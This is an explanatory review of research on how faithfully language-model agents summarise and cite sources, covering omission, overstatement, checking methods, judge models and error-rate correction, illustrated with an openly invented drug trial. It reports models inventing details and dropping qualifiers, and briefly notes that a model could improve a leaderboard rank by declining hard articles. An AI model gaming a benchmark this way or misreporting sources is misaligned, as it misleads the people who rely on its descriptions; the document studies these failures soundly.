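# How faithfully language-model agents describe the sources they have read, and what unfaithful descriptions do to later reasoning

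## What counts as a faithful description of a source

A language-model agent is a large language model that works in steps and can call tools, such as a search engine or a file reader. People use agents to find and read documents and report what they contain. A source is a document that the agent retrieves or receives. A description is anything the agent then writes about a source's contents, including a summary, a paraphrase or a claim with a citation. The person who asked, or another agent in a larger system, often reads only the description, so any error in it carries over into their decisions.

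Researchers call a description faithful when it matches its source. They used the word before agents existed, mostly for automatic summaries of news articles, and still disagree about what it covers. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) traces inconsistent labels in existing test sets to the unsettled question of how much outside knowledge a summary may contain. Researchers also disagree about how to treat omissions and whether an agent must have used the source it cites.

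### From search to answer

Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the developer documentation for the company's Claude models, describes how a search works. The model decides from the request whether to search. Anthropic's servers run the search and add the results to the model's context, the text available to it as it writes. The model can search repeatedly, typically one to three times for a single fact and ten or more for a comparison. Its final answer includes citations, each with a link, a title and at most 150 characters of the cited text, so a reader who checks only that snippet sees about a sentence of the source.

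Filtering can remove parts of a source before the model reads it. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026) announced that Claude can write and run code to filter search results before they enter the context. On two search benchmarks, this improved performance by an average of 11% and used 24% fewer input tokens, the word fragments that models process. But if the code discards a caveat, the model never reads it.

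Agents lose more detail from their sources on long tasks. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes a test in which an agent read eight synthetic review articles on ageing research, about 41,000 tokens each, took notes, and wrote a comparison. Once the context passed 180,000 tokens, a summary of about 2,800 tokens replaced everything before it. The summary kept all three of the main facts He checked for, including the lifespan of a laboratory worm, but none of the three figures from appendix tables. The agent then ran two keyword searches and wrote its comparison without reopening any of the articles. He chose the six details expecting this split, so the test shows how detail can be lost but doesn't measure how much is lost in general.

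Some systems also divide the work among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a lead agent that sends out subagents, which search separately and return condensed findings. After the lead agent has gathered enough, a separate citation agent goes through the documents and the report to find where the citations belong. The model that writes a sentence about a source may therefore be working from the page, a filtered extract, its own notes or another agent's summary, and a different agent may add the citation.

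### Truth, support and reliance

A description is faithful when it states what the source states, with the same scope and certainty, whether or not the source is true. The example below, in which both the source and the trial are invented, shows how faithfulness differs from related ideas.

> The drug's maker funded this 12-week trial in 412 adults over 65. Falls dropped 18% (95% interval 2 to 31).

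The interval expresses the uncertainty in the result: the data fit a drop as small as 2% or as large as 31%.

If the investigators made up their data, a description that reports the 18% drop with its interval is still faithful, even though what it reports is false. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, built this distinction between faithfulness and truth into a test that later work often adopts. A sentence s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary listener would affirm "According to P, s". Other measures assess the quality of P. The listener judges the sentence's full meaning in context, so "he was 25 years old" is first expanded to "George Harrison was 25 years old when 'Wonderwall Music' was released". That sentence is attributable to a passage that gives his birth date and the album's release date, even if the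 passage never states his age at its release.

A source supports a claim when its text is enough to establish the claim. A claim can be true without being supported by the source cited for it. If an agent writes that the risk of falling increases with age and cites the invented trial, the claim is true, but the trial doesn't support it because it compared no age groups. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of support. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of an output that says an account is above its limit, when the evidence may contain the same account and figures but show that the account stayed below it. Support applies to individual claims, while faithfulness applies to the whole description, so a description can be unfaithful even when all its claims are supported, because it leaves out the one that mattered.

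Reliance means that an agent's conclusion causally depends on a source. An agent can cite a source without relying on it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2025) illustrates this with a question about the capital of Germany. A model that learned "Berlin" in training may answer from memory, then find a retrieved page that agrees and cite it. Its output is identical to that of a model that took the answer from the page. Similarly, an agent could describe the falls trial perfectly but recommend the drug for reasons unrelated to the trial.

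Researchers use "faithful" to mean different things. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the agent retrieved the document, the document supports the claim, and the document causally affected the claim. They call support alone "correctness", and note that other authors call it "faithfulness". A published rate of unfaithful citations can therefore measure how often documents fail to support the claims or how often the agent didn't rely on them. Testing reliance requires quite different experiments, because comparing the claim with the document cannot reveal it.

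### Six descriptions of one trial

| Kind | Description | What its reader would wrongly believe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | In a 12-week trial that the drug's maker funded, falls dropped 18% among 412 adults over 65 (95% interval 2 to 31). | Nothing about the trial |
| Qualifier omitted | In a 12-week trial in 412 adults over 65, falls dropped 18%. | That 18% is a firm figure, and that nobody with a stake in the result paid for it |
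| Scope widened | In a 12-week trial that the drug's maker funded, falls dropped 18% among 412 adults (95% interval 2 to 31). | That the result covers adults of any age |
| Detail invented | In a 12-week trial that the drug's maker funded, falls dropped 18% among 412 adults over 65 (95% interval 2 to 31), most of all among women over 80. | That the trial reported results by sex and age, and that an 85-year-old woman can expect more than the average benefit |
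| Finding reversed | In a 12-week trial that the drug's maker funded, falls rose 18% among 412 adults over 65 (95% interval 2 to 31). | That people fall more often on the drug |
| Credited to another paper | A review of exercise classes reports that falls dropped 18% in a 12-week, maker-funded drug trial in 412 adults over 65 (95% interval 2 to 31). | That the review contains this result, and perhaps that two publications now back it |

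A qualifier (second row) is a caveat, comparison, limit of scope or statement of uncertainty that affects how a reader should interpret a finding. All five defective descriptions show partial fidelity, meaning that each is partly right but omits, strengthens, alters or adds something that matters. Even the reversed description gives the correct number, duration and age group, so a reader who checks only those details against the source will find no error.

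Formal definitions catch some of these defects and miss others. Ding and colleagues call a summary sentence supported if the document logically implies it, and contradicting if the document implies its negation. A sentence is fabricated if it does not contradict the document but is not implied by it, either alone or combined with knowledge of the outside world. The reversed finding is therefore contradicting, and the women over 80 are a fabrication. Whether the misattributed finding counts as supported depends on which document the checker uses. The description that omits the interval and funder counts as fully supported, because the trial implies every word of it. The description with the wider scope also counts as supported, because adults over 65 are adults and falls did drop 18% "among 412 adults". Readers infer the false claim about younger people, but the description does not state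 it.

### Which omissions count

A short description has to leave things out, so many working definitions of faithfulness ignore omission altogether. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) instructs annotators that a summary sentence stays consistent with its source even if it omits some or all specific details. It also permits broader terms in place of specific ones if the sentence maintains the original information, so a lenient annotator might accept "adults" for "adults over 65". *Averaging Bias* (2026) is stricter, counting a sentence as faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it. Both kinds of rule apply only to sentences that were written, so neither can flag a missing one.

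A better test is how the description affects the reader's understanding. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media. It calls an omission misleading when people who see only the preview understand the event substantially differently from people who read the article. In one example, the preview suggests a coordinated crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public concern that aggressive operations were hitting ordinary immigrants. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to single facts. It counts a fact as critical to a question if leaving it out could change how people interpret the issue, which trade-offs they consider or whether they answer yes or no. General context and descriptive metadata are not critical.

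Both tests depend on what the reader wants to know. For someone who asks how large the trial was, the funder is background. For someone deciding whether a parent should take the drug, the funder, the age limit, the 12 weeks and the interval all matter, while "412" could harmlessly become "about 400". An omission therefore counts against a description if, for the question at hand, it would materially change what the reader understands about the source or decides. Brevity excuses fewer omissions than it might seem to, since restoring "over 65" takes only two words. Li and colleagues allowed at most three extra words when they rewrote misleading headlines, and still fixed enough of them to build a test set, though some previews misled through the picture, which no new headline could fix.

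This test is hard to apply because people and models disagree about what matters. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a study of AI-written medical notes, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) asked two leading models to grade the importance of the same details. The models' agreement had a kappa of 0.177, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.662 with a written rubric, but that comparison also used different models and details, so the rubric may not explain all of the improvement. In the study by Wan and colleagues, human annotators' agreement was 0.541 on which facts were critical, compared with 0.947 on which side of the question an agent had taken. Li and colleagues report agreement above 0.8, but only after discarding every preview on which two models disagreed. The test is therefore usable only when someone writes down in advance what matters and to whom.

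A description that leaves out a source's hedge overstates the claim, even if it invents nothing. Fox and colleagues found this in notes that clinicians had written by hand. In one consultation, the doctor said "i think you've got a little contusion", but the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

### Added knowledge and marked corrections

Agents also add true information that the source does not state. An article in the test set of Ding and colleagues says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963. The summary says instead that he won the Masters Tournament, which is correct, but only a reader who knows golf could infer it from the article. The label for such sentences is "out-dependent", meaning that the source alone does not imply them but the source and outside knowledge together do. They made up about 9% of sentences on average across the models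 studied, while about 6% of the sentences by OpenAI's GPT-5 were unfaithful. Whether a checker counts out-dependent sentences as errors can therefore affect an error rate as much as the plain errors do. An earlier test set, FaithBench, had a "benign" category for additions that a reader would accept or welcome, but Ding and colleagues object that nobody can apply it consistently. The Masters addition is harmless for a golf fan, because it does not change what they think the article reports.

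Corrections are a harder case. Suppose a later reanalysis of the invented trial put the drop at 9%. An agent that writes "The trial reports an 18% drop; a later reanalysis puts it at 9%" describes the trial faithfully. The reader can tell what the trial reported, and "according to the trial" applies only to the first half of the sentence, so the second half needs its own source. Writing "The trial found a 9% drop" would be unfaithful, even though 9% may be nearer the truth. It would hide the trial's error, which a reader would want to know about before trusting the trial's other results. It would also leave no trace of the agent's correction, which could itself be mistaken.

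### Accurate sentences, misleading whole

A description can mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people examine 1,600 summaries of news articles, produced by older systems that only copied text from the source. They found at least one problem in 30.3% of the summaries. Most of these were broken connections, such as a pronoun separated from its noun. One summary joined "More than 200 climbers have died" directly to "to clean up the trash", though the article said that they died trying to climb Mount Everest. In 4.9% of the summaries, the connections were intact but the selection of text was misleading. Current models write their own sentences and seldom leave a pronoun without its noun, but they can still mislead through what they choose to include.

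A description of the invented trial can mislead in the same way, even though everything in it comes from the source: "The trial lasted only 12 weeks. The drug's maker paid for it. The drop in falls could be as small as 2%." A reader would conclude that the trial found next to nothing, because the description leaves out the finding and gives only its qualifiers.

Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, explain why logic misses such cases. Readers infer more than a sentence strictly implies. From "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her", they infer that the fight came first and probably caused the decision. If John had already decided before the fight, the sentence is misleading but not false. Unneeded caution can also mislead. "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" logically implies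 "It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%", but anyone who reads the second sentence will think that tariffs might not go up. A faithful description therefore needs to express the same certainty as its source, without adding or removing a "may".

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, accepts the point as a limit on those methods. It adds that splitting a claim into small parts may preserve its truth but lose what the whole implied, which is a problem for the many checking methods that begin with such a split. As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose asking a language model to list the inferences people would draw from a claim, checking each against the source, and lowering the claim's score for each one that fails. They report no experiment and concede that the model may list inferences that no reader would make.

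## How a description is checked against its source

Most automatic checks follow the same steps as FActScore, a 2023 method for grading biographies written by language models. A program splits the description into claims, finds the passages of the source that bear on each one, and decides whether those passages support it. The result is a support score:

> support score = supported claims / all checkable claims

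Khatchadourian adds that the passages should come from evidence saved from the agent's own run, and that anyone using the formula must first define "supported", including how much rounding to allow in numbers.

One description of the invented falls trial is "In a 12-week trial in 412 adults, falls dropped 18%, most of all among women over 80."

| Claim | Passage in the source | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
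| The trial lasted 12 weeks | "12-week trial" | Supported |
| The trial enrolled 412 adults | "412 adults over 65" | Supported |
| Falls dropped 18% in the trial | "Falls dropped 18%" | Supported |
| Falls dropped most among women over 80 | None | Not supported |

Three of the four claims have support, so the score is 0.75.

Language models split text into claims quite reliably. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 automatically extracted claims by hand. Only one misstated the original text, though another 13 made no sense out of context, for instance because they used "he" without a name.

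The size of the claims is a bigger problem, because it changes the score. Splitting off "there was a trial" and "the trial had participants" as separate claims would raise the example's score to five out of six, or 0.83, even though the description is the same. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), a study of long research reports written by agents, instead judged whole sentences and failed a sentence if any part of it failed. By that rule the example scores 0. There may be no single best size, since *CREDENCE* (2026) reports that earlier work found the best size depends on which checker gives the verdicts.

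Methods also differ in what they count. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares several that all report the share of claims supported by the source. Some divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims, one first discards claims that are irrelevant to the user's question, and one averages scores between 0 and 1 instead of counting supported claims. Two published support scores are therefore comparable only if the same method produced both.

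Relevant passages are harder to find in a long source. Huang and colleagues built a checking agent that searches for documents and uses a language model to summarise them. It then uses follow-up questions to retrieve details from each document that matter to the claim but are missing from the summaries. Without this last step, a checker would be comparing a description with a summary of the source instead of the source itself.

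### Coverage

The example description omits the funder, the age limit and the interval. An omitted fact gives the checker no claim to test, so if the agent deletes "most of all among women over 80", the support score rises to 1.0 even though all three facts are still missing. Some checkers also ignore omissions on purpose. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the study of AI-written medical notes, prints the instructions for a judge model (a language model that decides whether a source supports a claim) that its researchers use in production to check such notes. The instructions tell the judge that information missing from the note is not an error and must not be flagged.

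A second score can catch omissions by starting from the source. Someone lists the facts that a description should contain, and the checker counts how many of them it states:

> coverage score = listed facts that the description states / all listed facts

*TracSum* (2025) uses this formula for medical summaries under the name "claim recall". For the invented trial, the list might have six facts: the length, the number of adults, their age, the funder, the 18% drop and the interval. The example description states three of them, so its coverage is 0.5, and deleting the invented detail would not change that. The faithful description in the previous section scores 1.0 on both measures.

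The weak point of this measure is the list of facts that a description is expected to include. *TracSum* takes the list from a reference summary, while *Beyond Precision* (2026) extracts it from documents retrieved for the user's question. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) points out that a collection of documents may also contain details irrelevant to the question, and criticises some earlier methods for assuming a fixed number of facts that every answer should include. If the list contained every fact in a 20-page article, any short summary would score very low. If the reader had asked only how many people took part, the list would have one entry and the example would score 1.0.

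*Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) avoids the problem by using motor-racing data, from which a program can work out every fact that a description could correctly state. When models wrote free-form race summaries, DeepSeek-V3.2 left out more than half of the listed facts (coverage 0.42), and about half of what it wrote lacked support (support score 0.49). On a different task, explaining events in a race, the researchers told five models to state every fact that the data supported. Average coverage fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and only two models improved. The researchers tested only one such prompt, and a better one might have worked, but the result suggests that low coverage is not only due to models being asked to be brief.

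*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) proposes testing whether a description omits a particular fact by changing only that fact in the source, such as an age limit from "over 65" to "over 40", and comparing the probability a language model assigns to the same description given each version. The probability should change a lot if the description mentions the age limit and only a little if it doesn't. The method still requires someone to choose which facts to test.

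### Detectors and judge models

Verdicts are much less reliable than claim splitting. Researchers get them either from detectors, which are small models trained for this one task, or from general-purpose language models prompted to act as judges.

The best-known detector is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), from the search company Vectara. A hallucination is text that the source does not support. HHEM compares a response with its source and outputs a score from 0 (no support) to 1 (full support). Vectara uses these scores to rank language models on a public leaderboard. It asks each model to summarise more than 7,700 articles and counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The ranking leaves out articles that a model declines to summarise, but Vectara publishes the share each model did summarise, since a model could otherwise improve its rank by refusing the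 hard ones.

The leaderboard scores whole summaries, so its error rates are higher than per-claim rates would be. If each summary has ten claims and each claim has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of summaries will contain an error.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors and judge models on four sets of summaries that people had already labelled for faithfulness. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of unfaithful summaries that a checker flags) and specificity (the share of faithful ones that it clears). Guessing scores 50%. The hardest set was FaithBench, which has ten summaries of each of 75 news and encyclopedia articles.

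| Checker | Type | FaithBench | Average of four sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | Detector | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | Detector | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| GPT-4o | Judge model | 62.5% | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | Judge model | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| FaithJudge, using o3-mini | Judge model with labelled examples | 84.0% | Not measured |

These results are for whole summaries. FaithBench is unfair to some checkers, including HHEM and GPT-4o, because its makers picked articles on which those checkers disagreed. Splitting the summaries into claims first raised HHEM's score on FaithBench to 66.7%. Splitting didn't help GPT-4o, which averaged 73.0% on separate claims across the four sets, though with a different prompt. The judge models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones would probably do better.

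Tamber and colleagues developed FaithJudge, which helps a judge model assess a summary by showing it other summaries of the same article, with the errors that people marked in them. On FaithBench, it flagged 322 of 396 unfaithful summaries (sensitivity 0.81) and cleared 176 of 203 faithful ones (specificity 0.87). Those counts exclude summaries whose errors annotators considered benign or questionable. On the articles used for the FaithJudge leaderboard, where such summaries count as unfaithful, its balanced accuracy was 77.6%.

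FaithJudge can catch quite small changes. In an example from Tamber and colleagues, a news article called the chemical paraxylene "reportedly carcinogenic", and the summary by xAI's Grok-3 dropped "reportedly". FaithJudge flagged this, along with the claim that an earlier explosion at the plant caused no casualties or leaks, because the article said only that none had been reported. But the method needs people to have marked errors in other summaries of the same document, so it can rank models on a fixed set of articles but can't check an agent's description of a page it has just found.

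Detectors don't have this limitation, and they have improved. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* compares HHEM-2.1-Open with its commercial successor, HHEM-2.3. On news summaries from the RAGTruth test set, the newer version caught at least 75.8% of the unfaithful summaries, whatever the length of the source, while the open version never caught more than 37.7%. Vectara sells the newer version, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

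### How reliable human labels are

All of these accuracy figures depend on the human labels being correct. In most test sets, a person gives each summary one label, which is supposed to be "unfaithful" if even one sentence is unsupported. *Averaging Bias* tested whether people apply that rule or pass a summary when most of it is right.

The researchers had five judge models rate every sentence in four widely used test sets. They then combined the ratings either by averaging them or by a strict rule that gives 0 if any sentence has an error. A three-sentence summary with one error scores 0.67 on the average and 0 under the strict rule. The average correlated better with the human labels for all five judges on two of the test sets, and for three of the five on the other two. On HaluEval, the largest set, the most accurate judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the human labels when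 averaged and 0.39 under the strict rule.

Mistakes by the judges could produce the same pattern, because a single false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule. The researchers therefore labelled 492 sentences by hand to measure each judge's error rate. According to their proof, these rates were low enough that people who followed the strict rule would still have matched it better. The proof makes the simplifying assumption that errors on different sentences are independent.

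More direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five judges rejected at least one sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the test set. The researchers themselves reread up to 25 of them per set and agreed with the judges on 61 of 78 rejected sentences. They labelled only the rejected sentences, so they knew what the judges had decided. The 40% figure is the least reliable, because in that test set more than half of the sentences they sampled for hand labelling were fragments or too unclear to label.

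People can also miss errors within a sentence. They approved a sentence about "Resolution 20-0386" when the number in the source was 21-0386, and another that dropped a qualifier by stating that a city will provide land for housing, which was only a recommendation in the source.

This makes the checkers harder to compare. A strict checker loses points whenever it correctly rejects a summary that an annotator wrongly accepted, so some of the errors counted in the table above are probably correct verdicts. Tamber and colleagues also noticed wrong labels in FaithBench. The size of the effect is unknown, and it could change the checkers' ranking as well as their scores.

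Even experts often misjudge whether a claim is supported. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in agent-written reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that they had to pass hidden tests to earn their full pay. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four out of five test claims were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80%. The task was harder than comparing a sentence with one document, because the specialists had to check each claim against the wider literature.

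The specialists did much better when they reviewed a model's work. Over four rounds, AI checkers challenged existing labels and submitted evidence, and the specialists decided whether each challenge was correct. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose to 90.9%. Part of the improvement came from the AI checkers, which got better each round, but the result suggests that people are better at settling a specific dispute than at finding errors unaided in a long report.

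### Correcting a reported rate for checker error

An imperfect checker shifts the error rate that it reports. Suppose that a judge model examines citations and flags those whose source doesn't support the claim. It catches some of the bad citations and wrongly flags some of the good ones:

> observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models:

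> true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) reports that 15.9% of the working citations from three biomedical agents pointed to a paper that didn't support the claim. Nobody has measured the judge model's error rates against expert opinion. If its sensitivity were 0.85 and its specificity 0.92, the true rate would be (0.159 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.079 / 0.77, or about 10.3%.

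The correction is so large because nearly half of the judge's flags are mistakes. Out of 1,000 citations, 103 are bad, and the judge flags 87 of them. It also wrongly flags 72 of the 897 good ones (8%), for a total of 159 flags.

Lee and colleagues show that whether a judge overstates or understates a rate depends on the true rate. With the values assumed here, the judge overstates true rates below about 35% and understates those above it. Unfaithful descriptions are usually a minority, so false alarms tend to outnumber missed cases, and the corrected figure depends mainly on specificity. The table applies other pairs of values to the same 15.9%. One pair comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which a judge model decided whether points from different peer reviews were similar.

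| Sensitivity | Specificity | Origin of the values | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.813 | 0.867 | FaithJudge on FaithBench | 3.8% |
| 0.85 | 0.92 | Assumed | 10.3% |
| 0.871 | 0.968 | *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* | 15.1% |
| 0.85 | 0.99 | Assumed | 17.7% |

The measured values come from different tasks, so none of these rows gives the true rate for Jeong's audit. The rows do show that 15.9% is compatible with a true rate of 4% or of 18%. When Jeong had a second judge model check the citations, it flagged 10.6% of them. This is close to the corrected 10.3%, but only by coincidence, since the second judge has its own unknown error rates.

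To do better, researchers need a fairly large calibration set, a sample that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the assumed error rates came from 100 bad and 100 good citations checked by hand. The 95% interval around 10.3%, calculated with Lee and colleagues' variance formula, would then run from roughly 4% to 17%, even though Jeong's judge examined 4,649 citations. If the error rates were known exactly, the interval would be less than three points wide. Researchers could narrow the interval by labelling more good citations by hand, but hardly by running the same judge on more citations.

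The correction is also unreliable for poor judges. It divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result becomes unstable when this denominator is small. An error of one point in the observed rate becomes 1.3 points in the corrected rate when the denominator is 0.77, and five points when it is 0.2.

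Finally, the formula assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on new material as on the calibration set. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* made this assumption for comparisons between human reviewers, which its calibration set didn't include, and called it plausible but untested. For faithfulness checks, Vectara's tests provide evidence against it. HHEM-2.1-Open caught 52.6% of unfaithful interview summaries when the sources were shorter and 32.8% when they were longer, while on meeting summaries the share it caught rose with source length.

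If lenient annotators approve descriptions that contain errors, the judge's correct flags are counted as false alarms. This makes the judge's measured specificity too low, which in turn makes the corrected error rate too low.

### Which text to check against, and what to do when nothing turns up

A checker can compare the description with the text the agent saw or with a fresh copy of the source. If the journal corrects the invented trial's result from 18% to 9% after the agent reads it, a description that reports 18% matches the text the agent saw but not the fresh copy. If a filter removed the sentence about the funder before the agent read the page, the description can match everything the agent saw, and only a comparison with the full source reveals the omission. Comparing the description with the text the agent saw tests whether the agent reported its reading accurately, but readers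 usually care whether they have been told what the document says, and checking that requires the full source.

Checking a description against the text the agent read requires a saved copy of that text. In Khatchadourian's experiments with financial agents, the logging program had replaced some of the tool outputs with empty lists, so those records couldn't be used to check whether the agents' claims were supported. Live web pages can't reliably replace the missing text because they change.

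Some studies compare a description with more than its source. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* checks every claim against both the source and evidence from the web. A true statement that the agent added from memory can then pass even if it isn't in the source, so the score measures truth rather than faithfulness.

The other decision is how to count claims for which the checker finds no evidence. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts claims into supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual, and gives credit only for supported claims. Huang and colleagues keep "inconclusive" separate from "contradictory". Suppose a description makes ten claims. The sources support seven and contradict one, and the page cited for the other two won't load. The support score is 70% if the checker counts those two claims as unsupported and 87.5% if it leaves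 them out.

A checker that has read the whole source without finding a claim can fairly mark it as an error, as with the invented detail about women over 80. If the page failed to load or the search missed the right passage, "not found" is a poor reason to mark an error, because the fault is the checker's. Jeong's first count of made-up citations was more than ten times too high because it counted temporary download failures as nonexistent papers. Khatchadourian recommends reporting missing evidence as a separate category, so that readers can calculate the score with or without counting those cases as errors.

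## Omission and overstatement in summaries of one document

In the simplest case, a model summarises one document that is entirely in its context. Any mismatch between the summary and the document then comes from the summarising, not from a search that missed a passage or a page that failed to load.

A summary can invent a detail, omit a qualifier or widen the scope of a finding, as some of the descriptions of the fictional falls trial did. Widening can be subtle. For example, "The drug reduces falls in older people" extends a result from 412 people over 12 weeks to older people in general. A summary can also keep every fact and still alter the impression by changing the emphasis. This one reports each number correctly but puts the most favorable first: "Falls dropped by perhaps as much as 31% in this 12-week, maker-funded trial in 412 adults over 65, though the estimate was 18% and the lower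 limit 2%."

Omission and overstatement overlap. A summary that drops "over 65" omits a qualifier and widens the scope of the claim, which is one form of overstatement. Another is added certainty, as when "may reduce" becomes "reduces".

### How often models invent content

The best-known error rates come from detectors that mainly look for invented claims, so they barely measure omission, scope or emphasis. On the first version of Vectara's leaderboard, which scores summaries with the company's HHEM detector, invention had almost disappeared. A copy from August 2025 on the software index Ecosyste.ms lists an error rate of 0.6% for the best model and below 1% for several others. Late in 2025, Vectara replaced the original 1,000 articles with a much larger set, which it still uses. The lowest rate on the new set was 3.3%, for Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5,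 Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 all exceeded 10%, and the newly released Gemini 3 Pro reached 13.6%. These figures are a year old and cover models that their makers have since replaced, so they are only a rough guide to the models of late 2026.

Vectara expected higher error rates because the new articles are longer, up to 32,000 tokens, and about half are complex, such as a reference manual that explains which pins set an electronic device's boot mode. Within the new set, error rates generally rose with length and were consistently higher for complex articles, which supports this explanation. Length may also raise error rates because the prompt limits a summary to 20% of the article's length, so a longer article allows a longer summary, with more sentences that could be wrong.

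Vectara also changed the prompt slightly and apparently switched detectors, from HHEM-2.1 to the company's commercial version, which may catch more errors. The jump from 0.6% to 3.3% therefore doesn't show that models got worse, and harder articles may not account for all of it.

Changing the checker and the tasks can have an even larger effect. OpenAI's o3-mini-high had a hallucination rate of 0.8% on Vectara's old leaderboard but 12.5% in *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which used the FaithJudge method and included question answering and writing text from data as well as summaries. False alarms also inflate the rates, which matters most for the best models. If Vectara's checker, HHEM, wrongly flagged 3% of faithful summaries, nearly all of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's 3.3% could be false alarms.

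Some of the content that HHEM flags may also be true. Vectara's prompt forbids models to infer anything or use their own knowledge, so a correct addition counts against them as much as a false one. Outright reversals are rare, at least in scientific summaries. *SciZoom* (2026) tested models that summarised papers at several levels of detail, and the rate of contradiction between levels was at most 0.4%.

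People still invent less than models do when summarizing. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compared human summaries with those of five models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher on average for support, which could come from the source or from outside evidence. When only the source counted, the human summaries still beat the models' average on four of the five datasets. The exception was science news, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms.

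### What summaries leave out

In the same study, people rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who had written them. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness. Summaries by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored slightly higher for coherence, so a reader who judges a summary by how well it reads may prefer the less complete one.

The human summaries were also shorter relative to their sources, yet they conveyed more of what the raters considered important, which suggests that the models chose the wrong details to keep. The models also followed the order of the source more closely, while people reorganised it.

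*Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) found that shortening transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos tended to remove conversational hedges, while formal ones stayed about as common or became slightly more common. The "i think" in the doctor's remark about a contusion, quoted earlier, is a conversational hedge. A summary of an interview or a meeting may therefore lose more of the expressed doubt than a summary of a journal article would.

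### Overgeneralised findings

The most detailed evidence on summaries that widen the scope of a source's claims comes from *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025), a study of 4,900 summaries from ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarised 200 abstracts from leading journals, half of them medical and half multidisciplinary, and 600 summarised 100 full articles on clinical studies.

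They coded a text as generalised if its results included at least one of the following, illustrated here with the invented trial:

- a generic, meaning a present-tense claim about a whole category with no "some" or "18%" to limit it ("Older adults fall less on the drug")
- a result in the present tense where the past would limit it to the sample ("The 412 adults fall less on the drug")
- a recommendation ("Doctors should consider the drug for older patients")

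Two researchers coded the texts. A third coded 100 of them without knowing which texts came from models, and the kappa for agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.95. A summary failed if it went further than the original text. The coders did not judge whether broad claims were justified.

The table gives the number of generalised texts out of 100 for the medical abstracts. The second prompt told the model not to "introduce any inaccuracies".

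| Text | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original abstracts | 20 | – |
| Claude 2 | 19 | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | Not tested |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

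Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse. With the plain request, that conclusion depends largely on the results for ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, since ChatGPT-4.5 and DeepSeek both generalised less often than the older GPT-4 Turbo. Claude, however, got worse with each version, from 19 to 31 to 40.

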